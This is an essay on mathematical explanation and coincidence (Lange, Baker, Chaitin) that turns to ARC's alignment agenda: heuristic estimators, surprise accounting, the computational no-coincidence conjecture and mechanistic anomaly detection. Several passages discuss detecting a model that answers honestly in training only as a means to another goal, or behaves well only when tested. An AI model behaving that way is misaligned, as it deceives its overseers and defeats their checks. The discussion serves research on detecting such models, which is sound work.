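Lange argues in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014) that what counts as an explanation of a theorem depends on what strikes us about it. He uses examples that mathematicians have considered explanatory. If a theorem displays a striking symmetry, a proof explains it by deriving that symmetry from a similar symmetry in the set-up of the problem. If the theorem is strikingly simple, an explanatory proof uses some similarly simple feature of the set-up. Lange doesn't think that one pattern covers all explanatory proofs.

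One of his main examples is the theorem that the non-real solutions of a polynomial equation with real coefficients come in pairs. For instance, the solutions of x² − 2x + 5 = 0 are 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is the square root of −1. We can prove the theorem by writing a solution as a + bi, multiplying everything out and checking that a − bi works too. But this doesn't show why the solutions are mirror images of each other.

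Lange explains the symmetry in the theorem by a symmetry in the rules of arithmetic for complex numbers. The rules specify only one thing about i, that its square is −1, and −i has the same square, so replacing i with −i everywhere in a true equation gives another true equation. If 1 + 2i is a solution of an equation with real coefficients, the replacement turns it into 1 − 2i and leaves the coefficients unchanged, so 1 − 2i is also a solution.

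The formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers is also striking because it works whether n is even or odd. Suppose we pair the numbers from the outside in, without writing a second row. If n is even, there are n/2 pairs, each adding up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 such pairs and a middle number left over, (n + 1)/2. Both calculations give n(n + 1)/2, but the agreement looks like luck. The two-row proof treats even and odd n the same way, so the agreement is no longer surprising.

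Otávio Bueno and Melisa Vivanco question whether what Lange identifies in the complex-number example is a symmetry, and suggest that the proof depends on a feature of the underlying structure. Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* agrees that brute calculation doesn't explain, but holds that explanatory proofs differ from it in how easily we can take them in.

Lange's account also implies that if a theorem has no noteworthy feature, it makes no sense to ask why it holds once we have a proof. His example is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4.

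### What mathematicians judge explanatory

In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues chose a theorem with no obvious striking feature: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They took nine proofs of it from a book by Philip Ording and asked 38 mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University, to compare them in pairs. Each made 20 comparisons, choosing the proof that better explained why the theorem holds. The researchers told them to ignore how a particular audience might receive the proofs.

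The researchers used the 760 choices to give each proof a score. To measure agreement, they repeatedly split the mathematicians at random into two groups and correlated the groups' scores. Mejía Ramos (2021) reports an average correlation of 0.88 within the Auckland sample and 0.95 for the combined data. Scores from the two universities correlated at 0.91.

A written-out factorization of the equation into (x² − 5x + 4)(x − 1) = 0 scored highest, at 1.52, and a one-line statement of the factorization scored 1.23. The study's one proof by contradiction, a kind of proof that philosophers since Proclus have often considered unexplanatory, did fairly well at 0.78. A picture of a cube cut into blocks, the kind of proof that philosophers often use to illustrate explanation, scored −1.97. Only a computer approximation did worse, at −2.70.

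These results seem to contradict Lange's prediction, because the mathematicians mostly agreed on which proofs better explained this unremarkable equation. But the study also gives reason to doubt that they were judging explanation in Lange's sense. One of the nine proofs sets out the winning factorization in two columns and in more detail. The researchers consider the mathematical argument identical, yet this version scored only −0.18, which on their statistical model means that a mathematician would prefer the winning version to it about 85% of the time. The judges may have been choosing the proofs that were clearest to read, and even an unremarkable theorem can have a clear proof.

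Earlier studies were less direct. In 2015 Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well 80 adjectives described it. Mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory when they also found it useful, precise and not intricate. In a second study, 112 mathematicians rated the same proof using 20 adjectives, and their ratings showed little sign of agreement. But "explanatory" wasn't among the 20, so Mejía Ramos and colleagues don't regard that study as a measure of agreement about explanation.

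Some philosophers doubt that there is any mathematical explanation to study. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining, and that a proof explains only by giving people information relevant to their interests. Mark Zelcer argued in 2013 that mathematics has no explanations like those in science. Mejía Ramos and others checked how often mathematicians write about explaining, using a large collection of mathematics papers that had appeared online between January and August 2009. Mathematicians described their work as explanatory about half as often as physicists did, and people use such language in everyday English at about the physicists' rate. This is less often than Steiner suggested when he said that mathematicians routinely distinguish explanatory proofs, but it isn't rare.

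Resnik and Kushner's other claim, that an explanation is only a useful answer to somebody's question, matters more for Chaitin. If they are right, a truth can lack a reason only in the sense that no answer satisfies a particular person.

Several newer accounts accept that explanation depends on people and try to say precisely how. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos proposed in 2019 that explanations are whatever produces understanding. They predict that an explanatory proof will draw attention to its key step, help readers organize what they know and avoid overloading their working memory. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, also tie explanation to understanding but deny that understanding is just well-organized knowledge. In their view, it comes from meeting specific explanatory aims, which fall into several families. Pincock, in *Mathematics and Explanation*,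 argues that there are several kinds of explanation and says what they have in common.

Accounts based on understanding fit the comparison study better than Lange's does, since they allow the layout of a proof to affect how well it explains. They also allow explanations that are not proofs. D'Alessandro argues separately that such explanations exist, using the example of Galois theory, which explains why formulas solve some polynomial equations but not others. A drawback of these accounts is that a truth may have a reason for an expert but not for a beginner.

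### Coincidences and accidents

An everyday coincidence is two events with no causal connection. Mathematical facts don't cause anything, so Lange and Baker define mathematical coincidences in terms of explanation instead. In *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* (2010), Lange argues that a mathematical coincidence is more than a surprising result. Its two facts may have something in common that helps explain each of them, but no single explanation covers both. For example, any two theorems of arithmetic follow from the same axioms, but this alone doesn't give them a single explanation.

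Baker uses proofs to make a similar point. The fraction 355/113 agrees with pi to six decimal places. To prove this, we calculate pi by some geometrical or calculus-based method and then divide 355 by 113. Baker holds that the agreement is a coincidence because neither calculation uses any part of the other.

He also describes an apparent coincidence that was later explained. A function from the theory of elliptic curves has a series expansion whose coefficients include 196884. John McKay noticed that this is 196883 + 1, and that 1 and 196883 are the two smallest dimensions in which the Monster group, a huge algebraic object, can act irreducibly. Many mathematicians thought this was chance, but the later coefficients, starting with 21493760, are also sums of such dimensions. Richard Borcherds eventually found a proof connecting the two theories, and won a Fields Medal for this work in 1998.

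The mathematician Philip Davis concluded that every coincidence in mathematics has an explanation. This claim is stronger than Gowers's principle, which covers only outrageous coincidences. Baker thinks the only general grounds for such a view would be some version of Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, and he doesn't know what would justify applying that principle to mathematics.

Baker extends the idea to general statements. A true statement about all numbers, or all maps, is an accident if it has no unified proof, meaning one that doesn't divide into many separate cases. The more cases the best proof needs, the more accidental the theorem. He regards the four-colour theorem as an accident on current evidence. He treats the lack of a unified proof as sufficient for a theorem to be an accident, but not necessary, because proofs can fail to explain in other ways.

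His accidents therefore include some proved theorems as well as truths that have no proof. He suggests that Goldbach's conjecture might be an accident, and that some interesting mathematical truths may be "true for no reason". He began thinking about accidents when he noticed how narrowly the conjecture holds for the first few even numbers. The numbers 4, 6 and 8 can each be written as the sum of two primes in only one way, while even numbers near 100,000 can be written in hundreds of ways.

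Baker would still call the conjecture an accident if someone proved it for all large numbers and a computer checked the rest. Similarly, in 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 10<sup>27</sup> is a sum of three primes, and a computer check covers the smaller odd numbers from 7 up. By Baker's definition this theorem is accidental, which seems harsh, since one argument explains all but finitely many cases.

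Another difficulty is that the number of cases depends on how well we understand them. David Corfield's example of an accidental fact uses the invented word "cubeprime" for a number that is either prime or a perfect cube. Reversing the digits of thirteen in any base gives a cubeprime number. For bases 2 to 13 the results are 11, 13, 7, 17, 8, 43, 41, 37, 31, 23, 13 and 1. In any larger base thirteen is a single digit, so reversing it changes nothing.

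Six of these twelve calculations have a common reason. In a base b from 7 to 12, thirteen has the digits 1 and 13 − b, so reversing them gives b(13 − b) + 1. That number is never divisible by 2, 3 or 5. For these six bases it is between 13 and 43, and every composite number below 49 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so all six results are prime. The remaining bases need separate checks, so the fact is less accidental than it looks but still somewhat accidental.

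Baker also suggests that whether a truth is an accident may depend on the theory. Goodstein's theorem would be an accident in Peano arithmetic, which can't prove it, but not in set theory. However, he says every axiom has a unified proof, because it follows from itself. So if we add any accidental truth as an axiom, it stops being an accident in the new theory, although nobody understands it any better. His definition needs a restriction on which theories count, as does the idea that a reason is a proof.

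### Four truths without an obvious reason

The table applies the four accounts to a long block of Omega's digits that ZFC can't determine, the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, the Pythagorean triples theorem with its 200-terabyte proof, and Dyson's statement that no power of two written backwards is a power of five. Steiner, Kitcher and Lange mostly discuss theorems with ordinary proofs, so their verdicts here are inferred from their definitions.

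| Truth | Steiner | Kitcher | Lange | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long block of Omega's bits | No | No | The question doesn't arise | No, in ZFC |
| The Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a statement about proofs | Yes in ZFC, no in Peano arithmetic |
| The Pythagorean triples theorem | No, judging by the known proof | Arguably yes | No, judging by the known proof | No, judging by the known proof |
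| Dyson's statement | None known | None known | The question doesn't arise | None known |

Kitcher's reason for denying that the bits of Omega have an explanation would be close to Chaitin's. Both want an explanation to derive many facts from a small basis, which Chaitin measures in bits and Kitcher in patterns of argument. A theory that yields N bits of Omega needs about N bits of axioms, so it leaves as many unexplained facts as before.

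Some philosophers explain mathematical facts by what would happen if things were different. On their accounts, one fact explains another if the second would not hold without the first, but the first would still hold without the second. Omega's bits do have a reason in this sense, because if a certain short program ran forever instead of halting, Omega would be smaller and some of its digits would change. This is close to Raatikainen's answer to Chaitin, that the bits depend on which programs halt. But whether a program halts is as necessary as 2 + 2 = 4, so asking what would follow if it did otherwise means reasoning about an impossible situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also object that in mathematics, the ability to answer such what-if questions doesn't correlate with explanatory power.

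The proof that the Gödel sentence is true does surprisingly well on Steiner's test. It uses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. If we replace Peano arithmetic with an inconsistent system, the corresponding sentence is false, because such a system proves everything. If we replace it with ZFC, we get a similar theorem that depends on the consistency of ZFC. Consistency isn't unique to Peano arithmetic, but Steiner accepts the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which uses the fact that some prime appears an odd number of times in the prime factorization of 2, as it does for many other numbers.

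On Lange's account, the answer depends on how we describe the Gödel sentence. Written out in arithmetical symbols, it is long and unremarkable, and nothing in it needs explaining. Read as a statement that a certain formula has no proof, it is striking because it is true exactly when the system can't prove it, and the argument for its truth relies on that equivalence.

The Pythagorean triples theorem causes the same trouble for Kitcher as Tarski's algorithm. A computer can prove many theorems about colourings by translating each into a logical formula and searching through the possibilities, so a single pattern yields many conclusions. But the proof doesn't show why the colourings fail at 7825 in particular. If we changed the rule about which triples must have mixed colours, we would have to start the search again. On Steiner's account, this is a clear sign that the proof doesn't explain the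 theorem.

The corresponding statement for powers of three has an explanatory proof based on digit sums, and anyone who understands the proof can see why it fails for powers of five. Whether a number is divisible by 5 depends only on its last digit, and reversing the digits puts the first digit in that place.

On Lange's account, it may be a mistake to keep looking for a reason why no power of two is a power of five written backwards. An exception is extremely unlikely, so the absence of exceptions isn't striking. Mathematicians would certainly want an explanation if they found an exception, because that would be striking.

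## The claim that trained models always have a compact explanation

Dyson's statement is what we would expect from chance alone, while Gowers's no-coincidence principle concerns facts that would be extremely unlikely to hold by chance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded to study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, applies this principle to artificial neural networks.

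A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, used in a fixed calculation that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a large set of examples.

A trained network has a far lower loss than a network of the same shape with random weights. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* argues that this would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about the weights explained it. ARC concludes that some structure in the weights explains it, and that a computer could use a description of that structure. The description should cover the whole network, and ARC expects it to be not much longer than the network.

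One could object that the loss is low because training made it low. Christiano accepts this explanation in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows). But he also wants an explanation of how the model's particular weights produce these outputs from inputs of this kind.

### What the explanation is for

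ARC wants heuristic arguments about large networks because it doesn't expect to prove anything about them. A proof would have to bound the effect of every interaction between a network's parts, including those that have nothing to do with its behaviour. A heuristic argument gives a best guess based on the structure someone has pointed out and assumes there is no other structure. We reason this way when we expect a tenth of pi's digits to be 0.

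The explanation does not have to be human-readable. Christiano suggests that an explanation of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, might contain up to 175 billion numbers. ARC thinks it is unsafe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety. Philosophers who define explanation as whatever produces understanding would probably not call this an explanation, but ARC needs it only for certain tasks.

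One task is to notice when a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In training, the model predicts a steady picture because the diamond stays where it is. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture is the same, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off one stable arrangement of atoms, no longer applies. A program that had this explanation could detect the change and raise an alarm. Christiano hopes the same method would catch a model that gave honest answers in training only as a means to some other goal.

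Another task is to estimate how often a model will fail disastrously when no test has produced such a failure. Testing provides little information about failures this rare, so ARC wants to estimate their frequency from the model's weights.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a rule for filling the gaps in a heuristic argument. If we have estimated the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, we multiply the estimates to get the probability that both are true, and revise the result if someone finds a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

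Their example is a small circuit with three input bits, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. If we treat every step as independent, each intermediate value has a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the output has a 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 chance of being 1, or about 47%. The output is actually 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. The estimate is too high because the two values share an input and tend to agree. Pointing out the shared input is itself a heuristic argument, and it should lower the estimate.

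Some corrections are small and others reverse the conclusion. The rule supports the twin prime conjecture, and the known corrections only raise the expected number of prime pairs p and p + 2 by about 30%. The rule also predicts infinitely many prime pairs p and p + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a statement and any number of arguments and returns a probability. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always gives its best guess. The estimator should, for example, estimate a sum as the sum of its estimates for the parts, take account of proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence by default. Christiano and colleagues knew of no program that met all their conditions. *Towards a Law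 of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but ARC rejected the formal version that the paper tested.

Testing a circuit on random inputs also gives an estimate, but Christiano and colleagues don't count it as an explanation. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument. But the test doesn't show why, and it would work equally well if someone had obfuscated the circuit without changing its outputs. Testing is also impractical for very rare events. It would take about 2<sup>256</sup> tests to tell a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup> from one of 2<sup>−512</sup>, while an argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes do so quickly.

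### Surprise accounting

We can always explain why a circuit outputs 1 on every input by checking all the inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept this as an explanation but consider it a bad one, because every step seems to work out by coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a way to score explanations. The score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we have it, both in bits, and a lower total is better. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

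ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. It has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and some of the connections reverse the value they carry. Both halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
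| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the reversals in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE now adds only log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256 inputs.

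The pattern of reversals covers 15 pairs of corresponding connections and takes 15 bits to state. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The pattern of ANDs and ORs covers seven pairs of gates and takes seven more bits. With both patterns, we can see that the two halves always give opposite results, so one of them is always TRUE. This last explanation is a proof, unlike the previous two.

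ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its exact negation. This fixed the same 23 choices that the explanation lists, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The third explanation is less than a tenth of a bit better than the second, but it leads to the fourth. A search that kept only large improvements would have discarded the third and missed the fourth.

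Chaitin doesn't count a reason that is as long as the fact it explains. Surprise accounting allows such a reason, but it doesn't lower the total, which is still 256 bits after checking all 256 inputs. If a network has memorized a set of unrelated facts, ARC accepts a table of those facts as a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total. In the late 2024 overview *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many details missing. One gap is that the totals depend on what we expected beforehand. For example, pointing out the OR gate adds one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely.

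### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The question of whether every surprising fact has an explanation is too vague to settle, so ARC stated a precise version about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 20, there are about a trillion inputs ending in 20 zeros, and a random output ends in 20 zeros about one time in a million. We should therefore expect about a million of those inputs to give such outputs, and the chance that none do is roughly one in 10<sup>455,000</sup>. Hilton, an ARC researcher, explains that the coincidence has to be so unlikely that we wouldn't expect it to happen by chance in any circuit. When n is 20, there are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> possible random circuits of the size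 ARC suggests, so the coincidence is unlikely enough.

The conjecture is that there is a fast program, the verifier, that takes a circuit and a string of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the coincidence, some advice of reasonable length makes the verifier accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice does. "Reasonable" means that the length grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the circuit, though ARC thinks that growth only slightly faster than the circuit's own is probably enough. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction, because that belief rests on the general idea that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation.

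A circuit that flips every bit has the coincidence, since an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones, and the advice could point this out. The verifier must also accept some circuits that lack the coincidence. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, we expect only one match, so the chance of none rises to about 37%. Some circuits of this kind do have the coincidence and may have no further structure, so the verifier has to accept all circuits of this kind.

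ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could have done well by testing a few random inputs, without any explanation. In the final version, random testing is unlikely to find a match even when one exists.

Without the 99% allowance, the verifier would have to reject every circuit that lacks the coincidence, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which is widely doubted. The weaker version only requires the advice to make the coincidence plausible, not to prove it. ARC expects that ZFC can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the coincidence by chance. In that case the conjecture might itself be an accidental truth.

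ARC concedes that the conjecture could be false because of a flaw in its wording, which would reveal nothing about explanations. ARC thinks it is more likely that the conjecture is true for some uninteresting reason.

### What has changed since 2022

In 2022 Christiano divided ARC's plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a new case of some behaviour has the usual explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* he called finding explanations the main technical risk. The simplest hope was that an explanation would need no more numbers than the model has weights, so that a search could find the model and its explanation together.

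He judged this "not quite plausible" because of the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of some regularity might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. But he argued that gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, cause noticeable regularities only if they often arise by chance, in which case a search that takes no more computation than running the grid would also find them. He therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample. The conjecture is weaker than the claim that every model has a compact explanation, because it limits the computation needed to find an explanation but not the explanation's length.

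*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC had published by June 2026, gives one ARC researcher's personal view. It describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Detecting unfamiliar reasons, which was central in 2022, is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

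ARC's main technical goal is now what it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. According to this principle, for any type of network, some method estimates the network's average behaviour at least as well as testing does, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The method's performance is averaged over networks with random weights. ARC has such a method for one simple type of network, and it is more efficient than testing.

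To illustrate the restriction, suppose a quantity is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for all others, and we want its average over the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>. We check a thousand of them and find that 600 have the value +1. Generalizing from this sample gives an estimate of 0.2. A method like ARC's is based on the assumption that the unchecked values are independent of the checked ones and average zero, so its estimate is about 0.0000002.

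Trained networks are not random, so an estimator also needs advice about the structure that training has added. In 2022 Christiano held that any behaviour should be explainable from the weights and inputs, without reference to training. ARC now plans to record structure as it appears during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so thoroughly that reading its code is no more useful than running it, and a network's workings might be just as hard to recover from its weights. Christiano's earlier view could still be right, since an explanation may exist even if nobody can find it from the weights alone.

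ARC has also not settled what form the advice should take. The network AlphaZero learned board games without example games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed could reproduce it. AlphaZero is therefore very simple by program-size complexity, but running that program means repeating the whole training. The author suggests that the advice might consist of this program and a series of longer programs that run faster. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag".

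## Whether reasonless truths count against that claim

A trained model's behaviour is a mathematical fact, because the weights and the input determine the output just as the rules of arithmetic determine a sum. If some mathematical facts have no compact reason, some behaviours of trained models may have no compact explanation either, and ARC may be looking for explanations that don't exist.

The argument is valid, but the word "may" makes its conclusion weak. A stronger conclusion would require a truth that has no reason and is also the kind of fact ARC wants to explain. Omega's digits, Dyson's statement about powers of two and the theorem about Pythagorean triples lack reasons in different senses, and ARC's claim is compatible with some of them.

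In an online discussion of ARC's conjecture about circuits, one critic called the general no-coincidence principle almost certainly false. Some patterns hold for an enormous stretch of numbers and then break, and some truths have only astronomically long proofs, so the critic thought it would be a huge coincidence if no case ever combined the two. ARC replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. It gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument for this bias, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

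### Finite questions about a network

A formal system can determine only finitely many of Omega's digits, because the digits depend on whether programs ever stop. A network's output doesn't raise that problem, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. To find out how it behaves on a finite list of inputs, we can run it on each one and turn the record of those runs into a proof in Peano arithmetic.

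The proof may be far too long to be useful. A circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations of inputs, and a computer checking a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years. The question about models is therefore about how long the proofs are, and the hard tautologies in DeDeo's argument are more relevant to it than Omega is.

A model with no time limit, however, may be able to imitate any program if it can keep writing notes and reading them back, and then no general method can decide whether it will ever print a certain word. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies ARC's claim to a machine that can run every program, but cuts each program off after a million steps so that the halting problem doesn't arise. The cutoff loses little, because everything a real system does happens within some finite number of steps.

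### Incompressible weights

The weights of a large network may be incompressible, like a block of Omega's digits, but ARC does not require an explanation to replace them with something shorter. Its estimator takes both the weights and the explanation as input, and the explanation can be about as long as the weights.

ARC's philosophical argument for this allowance is that an object with much more structure than it has room for would be an outrageous coincidence. That argument relies on the no-coincidence principle, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that principle.

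Networks with random weights show that incompressibility by itself does not count against the claim. Almost all of them are incompressible, yet ARC's method estimates the average output of one simple type without using any explanation. It starts with the means and variances of the inputs and calculates approximate statistics for each layer in turn, through to the output. It also tracks how units vary together in pairs, triples and larger groups, as far as time allows. With 1,000 units in a layer and as much time as a few million test runs would take, it can track roughly all the pairs.

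ARC points out that "it's random" describes everything important about a random string, although no short program prints it. Researchers capture this difference with sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string is typical of all strings of its length, so its sophistication is very low. ARC suspects that good explanations will look more like a description of such a set than like a compressed copy of the weights.

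ARC has also considered using compression to explain networks. It would first find an estimator that works, without any explanation, on every network that can't be compressed efficiently. For other networks, the explanation would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. This approach therefore needs no explanation for incompressible objects, which Chaitin treats as having no reason.

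The weak point is the word "efficiently". Suppose an easily stated property holds for only one in 2<sup>k</sup> possible settings of the weights. We can identify any network with this property by its position in a list of all such networks, which takes about k fewer bits than the weights do. A strange property therefore always means lower program-size complexity, as ARC notes. But to rebuild the weights from the position, a computer has to go through every possible setting, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the size of the network. The counting argument doesn't provide an efficient compression, and a network that has the property by luck may not have one.

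### A network that has memorized random labels

Suppose we label each of a million photographs heads or tails by tossing a coin, then train a network until it gives every photograph its label. A network with no connection to the tosses would get them all right with probability 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, so the trained network's success has a surprisal of a million bits. The obvious explanation is a table of the tosses and an account of how the network stores and looks up the entries.

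The table takes a million bits, so on ARC's surprise accounting it saves nothing. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher accepts this and says that for a function chosen at random, there is no shorter explanation of why each input has the output it does. But ARC requires only that an explanation not be much longer than the network.

The table meets this requirement because the tosses are incompressible. If we give a computer the photographs, the network and a short routine for running it make up a program that prints the tosses. A counting argument shows that the chance that some program shorter than 999,980 bits can print them is less than one in a million. The network therefore almost certainly has at least 999,980 bits, minus the length of the routine.

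This count covers the labels but not how the network looks them up. A network may recognize each photograph through a complicated combination of small effects spread over all its weights, and the count doesn't guarantee a simple explanation of how it does this. It shows only that memorizing random facts, no matter how many, doesn't require the explanation to be longer than the network.

Allowing such tables creates another difficulty. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which David Matolcsi wrote after leaving ARC in early 2025, describes a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". Nothing inside the model explains why the two names go together, so an explanation must treat this as a brute fact about the training data. But if brute facts are allowed, someone could also count it as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever a test calls for it. Matolcsi saw no principled way to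 separate the two cases, and considered this the point where ARC's plan was most likely to fail.

The 2026 comment replies that ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, an explanation should predict how much less often a chess program beats a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than playing a set of games would. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and simpler ones are preferable. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" can be stored in a tiny part of the weights, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

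This reply is somewhat persuasive, because deceiving people takes planning and memory, and a computer could in principle analyse a network's machinery for both. But ARC hasn't tested the reply. The commenter says it isn't the main focus, and expects to be able to test it soon after ARC can explain networks whose tasks involve no outside data.

### How surprising a behaviour has to be

ARC doesn't expect every fact about a circuit to have a reason. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten, and which happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten. A good explanation would show that only ten bits matter, but not why the figure is 49%. The estimator would have to run all 1,024 cases to get that figure. If the outputs were coin tosses, we would expect about 512 ones, give or take 16, so 502 needs no explanation.

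The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) includes this restriction in its version of Gowers's principle, which is that if a circuit's behaviour is surprising, a short deductive argument explains it. The behaviour would be surprising if, for example, the circuit accepted far more inputs than a simple estimate predicts.

Some of ARC's critics think that many truths fall outside any such principle. They appeal to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the quickest way to learn what many simple systems will do is to run them. One commenter argued that some things are true simply because they are true, and gave the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. If an arbitrary automaton that takes 15,000 bits to describe is still running after 15,000 steps, there is probably no deeper reason for that. Truths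 like this vastly outnumber the elegant ones, such as the even spread of pi's digits, and the commenter saw no way to tell the two kinds apart except by mathematical taste.

Hilton answered that we can use the length of the statement instead of taste. With 10 bits we can single out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen, and none of the ten needs a reason. In general, if it takes n bits to single out an event, the principle applies only when the event's chance is much smaller than 2<sup>−n</sup>.

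This reply answers most of the earlier examples. Dyson's statement carries less than a billionth of a bit of surprise, because the odds favoured it so heavily. If Antihydra never halts, that carries about 1.4 bits, since the chance of that was 38% at the start. A particular block of a thousand digits of Omega had a chance of one in 2<sup>1000</sup>, which is a thousand bits of surprise, but writing the block down also takes a thousand bits. The arbitrary automaton is no harder to deal with, since running for 15,000 steps isn't surprising if most automata of that kind keep running.

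ARC's plan makes a similar allowance. According to the 2026 comment, ARC hopes a network with a trillion weights will have a single explanation, about a trillion numbers long, that is enough to answer typical questions about it. A question that takes n bits to single out may also need up to n bits of advice.

For circuits of the size ARC suggests, the coincidence in its conjecture about reversible circuits passes Hilton's test when n is 20, but not when n is 10. When n is 10, there are roughly 10<sup>7,800</sup> such circuits, and each has about a 10<sup>−445</sup> chance of showing the coincidence, so an immense number of them should have it by luck alone. But only about a million inputs end in ten zeros, so the verifier can try them all. Trying every input also works for larger n, because a circuit needs nearly 2<sup>n</sup> gates before we should expect the coincidence to occur by luck,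 and the time needed to try all 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs is then only polynomial in the circuit's size.

ARC's researchers found that the principle is true in a simpler setting. If we take three groups of 10,000 points and link each pair of points from different groups with a probability of 1%, we should expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. When a network has far more than ten million triangles, there is always a short piece of advice that lets a fast program detect this, and random networks almost never have such advice. One can prove this by showing that the links between two of the groups must be unevenly spread, so the advice only has to point out where. ARC decided that triangles were too simple to test the principle properly and moved on to circuits.

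Hilton's test doesn't resolve every example. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes one that troubled ARC, the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Its size must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4. A rough estimate that treats the entries as random predicts none beyond a size of about 40, yet mathematicians can construct many larger ones.

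Each of these grids has a structure, but nobody knows why a suitable structure should exist at every size. According to Matolcsi, ARC was more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that no one has found, and he thought this was an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on. If different sizes needed unrelated constructions, the conjecture would be an accident in Baker's sense, and a surprising one. The conjecture is a better candidate than Omega for a counterexample to the general principle, but it is unproved and is about infinitely many grids instead of one network.

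### Verifiers that make mistakes

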